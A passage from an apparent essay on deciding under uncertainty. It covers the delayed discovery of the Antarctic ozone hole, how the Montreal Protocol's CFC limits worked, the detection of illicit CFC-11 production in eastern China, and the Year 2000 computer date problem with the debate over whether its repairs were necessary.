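Many textbooks give a different account, in which NASA's software automatically rejected the low values, nobody noticed, and the agency found the hole only when it rechecked its data after the British paper appeared. The moral of this version is that people shouldn't let a computer discard unexpected data.

The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt corrected this story in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017) and admitted that he had told it himself. His account differs from Bhartia and McPeters's on some details: he says processing began in August 1984, not June, and that the software flagged values below 180 units. But he agrees that the team noticed the flags and investigated. Because Bhartia and McPeters were defending their own team and Schmidt also works for NASA, the best evidence is the conference abstract, which the team submitted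 five months before the British paper appeared.

In an interview for the British Library, Farman was still critical of NASA. He said it had flagged about 70% of the October data while nobody was looking, and complained that it would spend millions on a satellite but not pay one person to look at the results. He was wrong that nobody had looked, but his complaint about spending had some merit. Judging by the dates, the software caused little of the delay.

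| Period | What delayed NASA | Approximate months |
|---|---|---|
| October 1983 to June 1984 | Backlog in processing the data | 8 |
| June to October 1984 | Wrong readings from the South Pole | 4 |
| October to December 1984 | Preparing the conference abstract | 2 |
| December 1984 to August 1985 | Waiting for the conference | 8 |

The flagging rule delayed the team by days at most, while the backlog and the wait for the conference took up 16 of the 22 months. The range of 200 to 650 units was still a weakness because it was based on past values, which made it least reliable for an unprecedented change. But the software kept the flagged measurements, and the team could recover them by extending the standard profiles to lower totals. If the software had deleted them, the popular story would have been much closer to the truth.

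### Who had the missing piece

Four groups had, or could have had, evidence of the ozone loss. The Goddard team had satellite data for the whole continent but no ground measurement it could trust. The British had only ground measurements. The South Pole station had a record going back to 1961, but its readings for the crucial months were wrong. At the Japanese station Syowa, Shigeru Chubachi had seen unusually low ozone in 1982, but his results got little attention when he presented them at a conference in 1984. According to a reader's comment on Schmidt's article, people there told him to check his instrument's calibration. Shanklin thought Chubachi could not draw a firm conclusion because he lacked a long continuous record.

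Schmidt blames poor communication between separate groups, and Shanklin's comment on the article supports this. He said the British stations had timed some of their measurements to match satellite passes and sent the results to NASA. If so, the agency may have had useful readings, but not in the office that needed them. Shanklin added that he had also asked the satellite group whether it could confirm the low values, and that "fortunately there was no reply". A helpful answer might have deprived the British of their discovery. Scientists get credit for publishing first, which gives them a reason to keep early warnings to themselves.

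Communications were slow on the British side too, with full records usually taking more than a year to reach Cambridge by ship. Several years passed between Shanklin's first suspicion and the paper. Farman's caution was reasonable when the evidence was one or two Octobers of low ozone, but it was harder to justify keeping the readings out of the Canadian archive, where other researchers could have checked them without Farman having to claim anything.

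How much the delays mattered depends on what would have happened without the British paper. MercoPress's *Forty years since the discovery of the ozone hole* (2025) cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that, without the paper, the treaty limiting CFCs might have come up to ten years later. That seems far too long, since NASA was already due to present its map three months after the British paper. Schmidt expects other groups would soon have found the loss, and that their findings would have affected the negotiations in a similar way.

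### Records without a set purpose

It was lucky that Halley had a long record, since nobody started it to look for damage from CFCs. Even after chemists warned about CFCs, Shanklin and his colleagues thought it would take 50 or 100 years for anything significant to show up in their data. If the programme had been judged by the discoveries people expected from it, it might have closed.

The length of the record also helped explain the loss. Some researchers blamed the Sun, whose activity rises and falls over about 11 years, because ozone had dropped as solar activity declined. Their satellite series covered only part of a cycle, too little to test the idea, but Halley's record covered more than two and showed no earlier drop of this kind. The British had also measured winds and temperatures above the station, and neither had changed enough to account for the loss.

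Shanklin suspected that the backlog had helped him too. Someone who processes readings as they arrive tends to compare this week with last week and can easily miss a gradual decline, but he was comparing the late 1970s with the 1960s. Weather services can also easily miss gradual changes, because they collect most of their data for forecasts, which depend on current conditions and not on changes over the past decade.

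An instrument can repeat the same error for years, so the independent checks were as important as the long record. The two Dobson instruments at Halley agreed, and observers changed every two years, so one person's habits were unlikely to explain the low readings. The satellite measured ozone from above by a different method, and another team analysed its data. The South Pole episode shows the danger of relying on a single reference, even one that is normally reliable.

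### The monitoring network in 2026

Scientists define the ozone hole as the area where ozone is below 220 Dobson units. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a United Nations agency, has coordinated ozone monitoring for more than 70 years. WMO (2026) reported in September that the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst, on 29 September 2025, 36.7 million tonnes of ozone were missing, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. The agency also warned that the network of ground stations tracking the recovery is shrinking, according to Arete News's *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). A year earlier, the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day* (2025) had warned that satellite, balloon and ground programmes might all lose funding.

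After the good news of 2025, the 2026 hole reached 10.5 million square miles on 18 September, an area larger than North America. ABC News's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) appeared less than two months after the WMO report. NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, attributed the greater loss to weather and said that the long-term recovery was still on track. Someone could have concluded from 2025 alone that the recovery was faster than it is, or from 2026 alone that it had failed. Suzanne Paulson, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Kovac (2026), in *The hole in the ozone layer is healing*, that little can be learned from any single year and that the hole has been healing more slowly than scientists predicted.

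Better satellites reduce the risk of another delay like the one in 1983. Schmidt points out that their data are now available in real time, so many people would quickly notice a sudden rise in flagged values. The ozone layer's recovery is harder to detect because it is a small change spread over decades, much like the 1% a decade that scientists originally set out to find. Satellites wear out, and scientists need a common reference on the ground to tell whether a difference between an old satellite and its replacement comes from the atmosphere or the instruments. Bhartia and McPeters conclude from their own experience that satellites extend the reach of ground and balloon measurements but often cannot replace them.

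Countries in the ozone treaty have started to look for ways to fill the gaps. WMO's *Expanding the Watch* describes a series of decisions that began with a study of missing coverage and costs, followed by a mapping of possible sites. Later decisions encouraged countries to evaluate those sites and asked the treaty's fund to consider supporting a few pilot projects. The new sites would monitor the gases that the treaty controls, which helps show whether countries are keeping their promises. They would not replace a lost ozone station, and a ten-year gap in a record cannot be filled later. A smaller ozone hole may also make the stations that track its recovery seem less necessary, which is an example of the preparedness paradox.

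## Agreeing limits before proof: the Montreal Protocol

On 16 September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of CFCs, before anyone had proved that CFCs caused the ozone hole or confirmed any loss of ozone outside Antarctica. The agreement came 13 years after the first warning, and the cuts were too small to stop the gases building up. But the treaty let its members tighten the limits quickly, and within five years they had agreed to a ban.

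### The hypothesis of 1974

Mario Molina joined Sherwood Rowland's lab at the University of California, Irvine, in 1973, and the two set out to learn what happens to CFCs after their release. The British scientist James Lovelock had found CFC-11, one of the most common CFCs, in the air over the Atlantic, far from any factory. The atmosphere seemed to hold nearly all the CFC-11 that industry had ever made. CFCs barely react with anything and don't dissolve in rain, so nothing near the ground removes them.

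Molina and Rowland worked out that the gases would drift upwards for decades until they reached ultraviolet light strong enough to break them apart. That would free chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone (O₃) in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Together, the steps turn an ozone molecule and a free oxygen atom into two ordinary oxygen molecules. The chlorine atom is unchanged and can repeat them. On average, it destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere, the layer of air that holds most of the ozone.

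When the two published this in *Nature* in June 1974, it was an estimate based on theory. Chemists had measured the reactions in laboratories, but nobody had measured ClO in the stratosphere or observed any ozone loss. The predicted loss also kept changing as chemists remeasured the reactions. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss at about 7% in 1976, 16.5% in 1979, 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984.

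### Spray cans first

DuPont, the largest producer, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It told Congress in 1974, and newspaper readers in 1975, that it would stop making them if credible evidence showed a danger to health, and it argued that no such evidence existed. DuPont never specified what evidence would be enough and left itself as the judge, so its promise fell short of a threshold, which is a level fixed in advance that requires a stated action.

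Spray cans were the easiest use of CFCs to restrict. They accounted for about half of American CFC use, and manufacturers could switch to pumps, roll-ons or cheaper propellants. Oregon passed the first ban in 1975. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that could reasonably be expected to harm the stratosphere and, through it, public health, so the agency did not have to prove that harm had happened. In 1978 the US government banned CFCs in nearly all spray cans, and Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans.

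The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, chose a different limit in 1980, freezing its capacity to produce CFC-11 and CFC-12 and cutting their use in spray cans by 30%. European factories were running well below capacity, so they could still increase production under the freeze. World production fell for a few years and then rose again as manufacturers used more CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam, and as solvents for cleaning electronics.

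### A convention without cuts

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) opened talks on a treaty in 1982. The countries that had already banned CFC spray cans wanted a worldwide ban on them, and the Europeans, who had already capped their CFC production capacity, wanted a worldwide cap on capacity.

The negotiating countries couldn't agree on controls, so the Vienna Convention of March 1985 contains no limits on any chemical. Its members promised to take "appropriate measures", cooperate on research and share data. They also agreed a procedure for adding protocols, which are separate treaties with specific duties, and asked UNEP to restart talks on one for CFCs. Forecasts of ozone loss were near their mildest at the time, and the British paper on the ozone hole came out two months later. The convention did nothing directly for the ozone layer, but it meant that negotiators already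 had a forum and a mandate when the hole was reported.

### How the Protocol worked

The Protocol covered five CFCs and three halons, which are related gases used in fire extinguishers. Richer countries had to hold their CFC use at its 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 20% below that level from mid-1993 and 50% below from mid-1998. They had to freeze their halon use from 1992. The treaty limited both production and consumption, and it defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports so that a country couldn't meet its target by buying abroad.

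The limit applied to CFCs as a group. Negotiators weighted each gas by its ozone-depleting potential, the amount of ozone a tonne of it destroys relative to a tonne of CFC-11. CFC-11 has a weight of 1, and CFC-113, a solvent, has a weight of 0.8. A country that used 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and 50 tonnes of CFC-113 had a weighted total of 100 + 50 × 0.8 = 140. A 20% cut lowered this to 112, which the country could reach by giving up 28 tonnes of CFC-11, 35 tonnes of CFC-113 or a mixture of the two. Japan's electronics industry relied on CFC-113, so this flexibility made the treaty easier for Japan to accept.

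The treaty would enter into force on 1 January 1989 if at least 11 countries, accounting for at least two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. The United States and the European Community together used well over half, so the treaty had little chance of starting without both. That protected each from being the only one to pay for the cuts. By the planned date, countries with more than 80% of consumption had ratified.

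Members also had to stop importing the controlled gases from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. Later they would stop importing products that contained the gases, such as refrigerators, and consider banning imports of goods made with them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents. In 1993 they decided that this last ban was not feasible, because a cleaned circuit board keeps no trace of the solvent. The trade rules made it harder for producers to move to a country outside the treaty, and made it expensive for countries to stay outside.

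Poorer countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay every step by ten years. China and India had nearly 1.9 billion people between them, so at that limit they could have used about 560,000 tonnes a year, about half of what the whole world used in 1986 and enough to cancel the cuts elsewhere. Neither would join without help to pay for substitutes. In London in 1990, the members created a fund to cover the extra costs of switching, with $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992.

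The fund is still running. Members meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, in November 2026 agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. Of this, $360 million is new money and the rest is left over from earlier years.

Two further provisions kept the treaty up to date. At least every four years, expert panels must review the science, the effects of ozone loss, and the technology and cost of alternatives. Members can then adjust the limits on any gas the treaty already covers. They must first seek consensus. If that fails, they can adopt the change by a two-thirds vote that has enough support among both rich and poor countries. The original 1987 rule instead required the majority to account for at least half of consumption. An adjustment binds every member about six months after formal notice, without new ratification. Adding a new gas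 takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

A government can therefore be bound by a limit it opposed, which states usually refuse to accept. It could leave the treaty, but would then face the trade restrictions. In practice, members have made adjustments by consensus.

### CFC-11 from a freeze to a ban

The limits on CFC-11 show how much the adjustments mattered:

| Agreed in | Richer countries | Poorer countries |
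|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze from 1989, 20% cut from 1993, 50% cut from 1998 | The same steps ten years later |
| London, 1990 | 50% cut from 1995, 85% from 1997, ban from 2000 | Freeze from 1999, 50% cut from 2005, 85% from 2007, ban from 2010 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% cut from 1994, ban from 1996, apart from a few essential uses | London schedule kept |

A rough calculation for CFC-11 shows that a 50% cut was too small to stop the gas from building up. In 1987 the atmosphere held about 5.5 million tonnes of it. The gas lasts about 52 years on average, so sunlight destroyed about 1/52 of it each year, or about 105,000 tonnes, while people released about 350,000 tonnes. Halving emissions to 175,000 tonnes a year would still have added the gas faster than sunlight destroyed it. Just holding the amount steady needed a cut of about 70%. Most CFCs last longer than CFC-11 and would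 have needed even deeper cuts.

### What negotiators knew in September 1987

The negotiators had good evidence that CFCs were building up. Concentrations of CFC-11 and CFC-12 had nearly doubled between 1975 and 1985. In 1986 an international assessment led by NASA and the WMO concluded that emissions at the 1980 rate would eventually cut the world's ozone by about 9%. In April 1987 modellers compared their results in Würzburg, West Germany, and found that their models agreed reasonably well on how much each gas would contribute to ozone loss.

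The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol had no confirmed sign that the predicted worldwide ozone loss had begun. They also had no accepted explanation of the ozone hole, which some scientists blamed on chlorine and others on winds or the Sun.

The best evidence came just too late for the treaty negotiations. In August and September 1987, NASA flew a converted spy plane from southern Chile into the Antarctic ozone hole. On 16 September, the day the treaty was signed, the plane's instruments recorded chlorine monoxide (ClO) rising steeply inside the hole as ozone fell. The scientists announced their findings two weeks later. In March 1988 a NASA-led panel reported that ozone had also declined by about 2–3% since 1969 over the northern mid-latitudes, where most people in rich countries live.

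The proof changed DuPont's position. Early that March its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Less than three weeks later, after the panel had reported, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

Governments agreed to the 50% cut before the science was certain, but by the time they agreed to the ban in 1990, they knew that chlorine caused the ozone hole and that ozone was declining elsewhere.

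### Why they agreed

The ozone hole probably added urgency to the negotiations, though it's unclear from the documents how much. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, disputes that fear of the hole explains the agreement. He writes in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that delegates deliberately left it out of their discussions because nobody could yet explain it. Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) also gives more weight to the 1986 assessment than to the hole, because the assessment provided delegates from opposing camps with one set of facts to argue from. But leaving the hole out of the talks couldn't make delegates, ministers or voters forget it. The US government adopted its toughest position in late 1986, when satellite pictures of the hole were already famous.

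Another explanation is that the treaty's expected benefits far exceeded its costs, at least for the United States. The EPA estimated in 1988 that the treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3,575 billion by 2165, mostly from avoided deaths from skin cancer. Even acting alone, the United States would have gained about $1,373 billion. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) uses these figures to explain why the country led on ozone but held back on climate change.

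These benefits rest on many assumptions, including how much people would sunbathe in the 22nd century and how much to value a life saved then. But the benefits exceed the costs by so much that the assumptions hardly matter. If the costs were certain and the benefits depended on the theory being right, the cuts were worth making as long as the theory's chance of being right was above 21/3,575, or about 0.6%. In 1987 no serious scientist put the chance that low. A government can therefore justify acting on a theory-based estimate without knowing the exact probability that the theory is right.

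The EPA finished the full analysis after the signing, but the president's economic advisers had reached a similar conclusion in the spring of 1987. The advisers helped defeat officials who wanted a weaker treaty. Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, reportedly suggested that people could wear hats and sunglasses instead. The analysis does not explain why Britain or France signed, since their governments had seen the same science and resisted deep cuts until late in the talks.

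The most cynical account is that DuPont wanted the treaty because it could sell expensive substitutes in place of CFCs, which any chemical company could make cheaply. The company had stopped most of its research on substitutes around 1980 and told the government in 1986 that it could have some ready in about five years if the market justified it. Limits on CFCs would create that market. By then American industry also preferred an international treaty to another law that bound only American companies.

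Substitutes for CFCs helped bring about the protocol, but the timing suggests they were not the main cause. In 1987 DuPont had no substitute ready for large-scale sale, and industry lobbied for a cap on growth, not a 50% cut. Companies had revived their research on substitutes because they expected regulation. Substitutes did weaken the argument that modern life could not continue without CFCs. They mattered more in London, when companies had begun building factories to make them.

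None of this explains why nearly 200 countries joined, including many with little to gain by acting early. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), credits the trade rules. Each country would otherwise have done best to let others make the cuts, but the rules meant that once most of the market was inside the treaty, a country that stayed out would lose its suppliers and customers. The money for poorer countries then made joining affordable. This seems the best explanation of the treaty's reach, though it assumes that a large group of countries already wanted to act. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* counts the Protocol among the rare treaties that every country has ratified.

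### Worlds without the treaty

Scientists understand the chemistry of the ozone layer well enough to model what would have happened without the treaty. *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulates an atmosphere in which emissions grow by 3% a year. In the simulation, 17% of the world's ozone was gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The ozone hole lasted all year, and the ultraviolet light that burns skin more than doubled at mid-latitudes in summer.

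Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues looked at a shorter period in *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* (2015). They found that without the Protocol, the Antarctic ozone hole would have been 40% larger by 2013, and a large hole would have opened over the Arctic in the cold spring of 2011.

CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases. The treaty's 2022 scientific assessment estimated that the treaty will avoid 0.5–1°C of global warming by mid-century, compared with a scenario in which ozone-depleting substances increased by 3–3.5% a year without controls.

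The long-range results depend on that assumption. Growth of 3% a year multiplies emissions tenfold in 78 years, the time from the signing to 2065. The extreme figures describe a world that never responds, but people would surely have acted at some point as the damage became obvious. It would be fairer to compare the treaty with one signed five or ten years later. The delay would have done much less damage than having no treaty, but CFCs last so long that each year of it would still have affected the ozone layer for decades. The 2013 figures are more useful for judging the treaty because they need less guesswork about how people would have behaved.

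There is also direct evidence that the treaty is working. Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, used a method climate scientists developed to distinguish human influence from natural variation. They simulated the pattern of recovery, by month and altitude, that falling levels of ozone-depleting gases should produce, and looked for it in satellite measurements. By 2018 the match was strong enough to rule out natural variation with 95% confidence.

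### The CFC-11 that should not have existed

Countries report their own production to the treaty's secretariat, and by 2010 they reported making almost no CFC-11. Old refrigerators and insulating foam still leaked it, but those leaks should have shrunk.

Scientists can check the reports by measuring the atmosphere, because yearly emissions equal the amount destroyed plus the change in the amount present. In 2012 the atmosphere held roughly as much CFC-11 as in 1987, after rising and falling in between, so about 105,000 tonnes a year was again breaking down. The total was falling by only about 50,000 tonnes a year, so emissions had to be about 55,000 tonnes a year, which leaks could plausibly explain.

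After 2012 the decline slowed by about half. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, concluded that changes in air circulation explained part of this, and that emissions had also risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%. Leaks from old equipment could not plausibly have produced such a rise, so somebody was probably making CFC-11 again. Several kinds of evidence led to the source:

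1. The gap between concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres widened, which meant that the new source was in the north.
2. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 arrived together with other industrial gases typical of air from eastern Asia.
3. In the summer of 2018, reporters from *The New York Times* and investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese makers of insulating foam. Eighteen companies told the campaigners that they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives.
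4. Stations on islands in South Korea and Japan recorded spikes of the gas when the wind blew from China. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used weather models to trace the air back, mainly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

China sent inspectors to the factories, and by 2019 both Chinese and global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier levels. The cheating was detected through measurements set up for science, after the treaty's self-reporting had missed it entirely. But eastern China accounted for only about 40–60% of the global rise in the 2019 analysis, and a large part of the world had no station close enough to locate other sources there.

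That gap remains. At the November 2026 meeting, members discussed adding stations in regions that have few, especially in the global South, but could not agree on arrangements for the host countries. They also faced another mismatch between the amount of a gas in the air and what countries report, this time for HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas. On that problem, the Ozone Secretariat's account of the meeting records only a request for more analysis and a decision encouraging countries to share data voluntarily.

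### Recovery so far

The members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. According to the WMO, the level of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third of the way from its peak around 2000 to its level before the ozone hole. In 2022 the scientific panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level in about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if countries kept their policies in place.

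Those dates are now the earlier estimate. NOAA has posted the executive summary of the new edition, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), and the full report is due at the end of the year. The treaty helped even in a bad year. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, but NOAA and NASA calculated that it would have been 1–2 million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000.

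The main threat to the dates is the treaty's exemption for ozone-depleting gases that companies use as feedstocks, the raw materials for making other chemicals. Negotiators exempted them because they assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that these emissions are now holding back the recovery. The *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) calculated that eliminating them could return chlorine at mid-latitudes to its 1980 level almost four years sooner, and Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that the delay could reach a decade. The 0.5% was another theory-based estimate, and the members can close the exemption if they accept that it was wrong.

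The treaty's members have already extended it beyond protecting the ozone layer. The HFCs that replaced CFCs do not destroy ozone, but many are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 the members agreed in Kigali to cut them too. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). Using the Protocol instead of a separate climate treaty let the members rely on its existing expert panels, fund and trade rules.

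## Repairing everything by a fixed date: the Year 2000 problem

Repairs for the Year 2000 problem had to be finished by 1 January 2000, whereas the countries that signed the Montreal Protocol chose their own dates for cutting CFCs and could change them later. Engineers knew years ahead that many computers would misread the date, a fault also known as Y2K or the millennium bug, but they did not know how many machines had it or how much harm it would do. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. People still disagree about whether most of the money was wasted.

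### The two-digit year

Programmers in the 1960s wrote years with two digits because storage was expensive and a punched card had only 80 columns. They rarely expected their programs to last until 2000. A program that works out someone's age subtracts the year of birth from the current year. For a woman born in 1934, two-digit years give the right answer in 1999 and nonsense a year later:

1999: 99 − 34 = 65

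2000: 00 − 34 = −34

In 2000, a program that stored years as two digits would subtract 34 from 00 and calculate the age of a woman born in 1934 as −34. A pension program that pays everyone aged 65 or over would stop paying her. If it dropped the minus sign, it would treat her as 34.

Martyn Thomas's *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) lists dozens of errors like this. Payroll software at the German Opera in Berlin calculated the age of a child born in 1995 as 95 and refused the parents a family subsidy. A video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for a film that seemed to be 100 years overdue, or $2.50 a day for 36,500 days. Some errors came years early, as in 1992, when a 104-year-old American born in 1888 received an invitation to join a class of four-year-olds because 92 − 88 = 4.

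Some personal computers would also reset their clocks to 1980. Some programmers had used "99" to mark the end of a file. Others knew that century years are not leap years but forgot the exception for years divisible by 400, so their programs had no 29 February 2000. The most alarming possible faults were in embedded systems, the small processors inside lifts, pumps, alarms and power stations. Many of these processors kept track of dates, and equipment owners often did not know they were there.

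### How organisations made the repairs

An organisation first had to list everything it owned that might contain the fault. Young (2000), who managed two of these projects, found in *Reflection on Y2K* that many firms had no complete list and spent months making one. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. Martyn Thomas asked 60 computing directors from one large British group whether they could rebuild their key systems without introducing errors, and none was confident. Staff had changed the programs over the years, kept the changes in their own folders and then left.

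Managers then ranked the systems on the list by importance. The US government separated "mission-critical" systems from the rest and picked out the 43 programmes that mattered most to public health, safety and well-being (Dorobek, 1999, *Government nearly ready for 2000, administration says*). Less important systems could wait until after the deadline.

For each faulty system there were three main remedies:

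- Programmers could expand every year to four digits. This cured the fault, but they had to change the programs, the stored data and every connected system together.
- They could leave the data alone and teach the program to guess the century, a method called windowing. For example, it might read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999.
- They could replace the system, which often brought new features, delays and rushed testing.

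Windowing was cheaper, but it only postponed the problem. A program with the window above would read 2020 as 1920. Companies that exchanged data also had to choose the same window. If one split the century at 20 and the other at 50, the first company's programs would read a loan due in "25" as due in 1925, and the second's would read it as 2025.

Young estimated that testing took between 50% and 80% of the total effort. The most revealing test was to set a system's clock to the last minutes of 1999 and watch what happened. When Chrysler did this at a car plant in 1997, the security system locked and nobody could get in or out. When a Swedish nuclear utility tried it in 1998, the computers shut down the reactor.

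Because tests could miss problems, organisations also prepared to work by hand and to put extra staff on duty in case systems failed. *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001) reports that Hewlett-Packard bought 60 satellite telephones in case the ordinary network failed. At a conference a few weeks after the date change, someone asked Joe Weiss of the Electric Power Research Institute why he had not told people that the American power grid would work, and he replied, "We did not know that it would work."

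The US government monitored the date change from an Information Coordination Center with about 175 to 200 staff, who marked each sector green, yellow or red as reports arrived. Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000) records that they worked around the clock from 30 December to 3 January. For the first time, emergency managers in all 50 states were on duty at once for the same possible disaster. Monitoring resumed for the leap day, 29 February.

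### The institutions that drove the work

Y2K repairs earned no revenue, and many firms put them off. In March 1998, *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, a report by Congress's investigators at GAO, warned that many federal agencies were behind schedule and would not fix all their critical systems in time. Congressman Stephen Horn graded the agencies in quarterly report cards, so slow ones could expect public embarrassment.

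President Clinton had set up the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion that February, with John Koskinen in charge. Koskinen had little formal power, and House proposals to give the council more authority were not adopted, as a Senate committee noted in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999). The council relied on more than 20 working groups that brought each industry's trade associations together with a federal agency. By November 1999 the government had repaired 99% of its mission-critical systems. Koskinen still told Congress that "not every system will be fixed", according to International Information Programs' *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations* (1999).

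Companies that knew which devices were faulty had reasons to keep quiet. They might be sued if they said a product was safe and it failed, and rivals who pooled their findings might break competition law. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of October 1998 limited the liability of companies that shared information in good faith, even if it turned out to be wrong, and eased some of the concerns about competition law. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, reminded companies that its anti-fraud rules still covered what they told investors about Y2K.

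Auditors had perhaps the most influence over company boards. By 1997 most audit firms had told clients that they would want assurance about critical systems before approving the accounts, because accounts assume that the business will continue. This got quick results but also led to some abuse. Martyn Thomas recalls suppliers refusing to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, so that customers would buy new models.

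Britain set up Taskforce 2000 in 1996 to alert private companies to the problem, and the next government added a better-funded agency, Action 2000, whose budget grew from £1 million to £17 million. Another £70 million went to helping small and medium-sized firms learn how to find and fix the fault. The British standards body published four rules that could be cited in contracts and audits, including that no date should interrupt a system's operation.

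Abroad, the United Nations and the World Bank called a meeting in December 1998. About 120 countries sent delegates, and Koskinen thought that probably half of them weren't sure why they were there. Two months later the International Y2K Cooperation Center opened with World Bank money. It sent a bulletin to contacts in more than 170 countries about every ten days and ran regional conferences. The Center passed on what the early starters had learned but did not repair computers itself, and it reported that sharing these lessons saved money (International Y2K Cooperation Center, 2000). In 1996 experts put the cost of repair at $1 to $2 per line of code and expected it to pass $4, but it fell to a few cents as automatic tools improved.

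### What it cost

Nobody kept a common set of accounts for the repairs. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, has the best collection of cost estimates, most of which come from government departments or from firms that advised on computing.

| Spending covered | Estimate | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | $8.34 billion | Office of Management and Budget |
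| United States, public and private | About $100 billion | Commerce Department |
| United States, public and private | $134 billion | International Data Corporation |
| United States, public and private | $150–225 billion | Gartner Group |
| Private organisations worldwide | $200 billion | International Y2K Cooperation Center |
| World | $320 billion | International Data Corporation |
| World | $500 billion | A *Newsweek* journalist |

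Estimates of Y2K spending in the United States alone differ by a factor of more than two. Some of that spending would have happened within a few years anyway, because firms replaced old computers early and charged them to Y2K. Even the lowest estimate, $100 billion, was roughly 1% of US GDP in 1999.

### Whether the repairs were necessary

The economist Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that the repairs prevented some minor problems but that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted. The main evidence is that countries and businesses that did little had no more trouble than those that did a lot. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999. Much of Eastern Europe and millions of small businesses almost ignored the problem. Their computers mostly worked in January 2000, and people fixed the ones that didn't.

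Quiggin thinks officials could have seen during 1999 that critical systems were unlikely to fail in 2000. Gartner had predicted that about 35% of failures would occur in 1999, as programs began to handle dates in 2000, which implied about twice as many afterwards. Since nobody had reported a failure of a critical system in 1999, the forecast implied that none would follow. Quiggin argues that organisations should therefore have repaired only the few systems that could not be allowed to stop, and fixed the rest if they failed. He thinks they did not because a manager who recommended waiting would be blamed, and perhaps sued, if anything broke, while nobody would sue over unnecessary repairs.

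The argument about 1999 is weaker than it looks, because organisations had already been repairing critical systems for years. The absence of failures is therefore little evidence of what unrepaired systems would have done. The argument about Italy is harder to answer, and defenders of the repairs have offered several replies.

Martyn Thomas points to serious faults that engineers found before 1 January 2000. Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missile would have failed to fire. The US Coast Guard found errors that would have made ships lose their steering. Consultants found a fault on BP's oil platforms that BP told them justified its whole Y2K programme. These examples come from people who worked on the repairs, and Thomas had led Deloitte's international Y2K business. But Quiggin had also taken a public position before the date.

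Others answer that Italy had done more than its government knew. When the new Italian coordinator called the main utilities, Umpleby reports, they told him, "It's been fixed." Multinational companies had been working with their Italian suppliers for some time. Late starters were also left with a shorter list of things to check, partly because only six to eight manufacturers made the control systems that caused the most worry in power and water networks. The Conversation argues that software suppliers also sent corrected versions worldwide, so people who did nothing benefited too. Quiggin replies that if copying others worked so well, Australia should have done it as well. That is a fair criticism of Australia, but the first countries to start repairs had nobody to copy.

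The defenders also argue that less computerised countries had less to repair. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. The Cooperation Center's figures partly avoid this dispute by using telephone lines as a rough measure of how much digital equipment each country had. The Center found that in 1999 the United States spent $195 per line, Italy $97 and Venezuela $38. If these numbers are even roughly right, Italy is a poor example of a country that did nothing, since it spent half as much per line as the United States and started later, when repairs were cheaper.

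Quiggin's case is strongest on embedded systems. In late 1998, experts projected that 2–3% of these chips would fail, but tests in the last months of 1999 pointed to a rate of 0.001%. With about seven billion embedded systems in the world, the forecast dropped from at least 140 million failures to about 70,000. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates, and about three of those had a fault.

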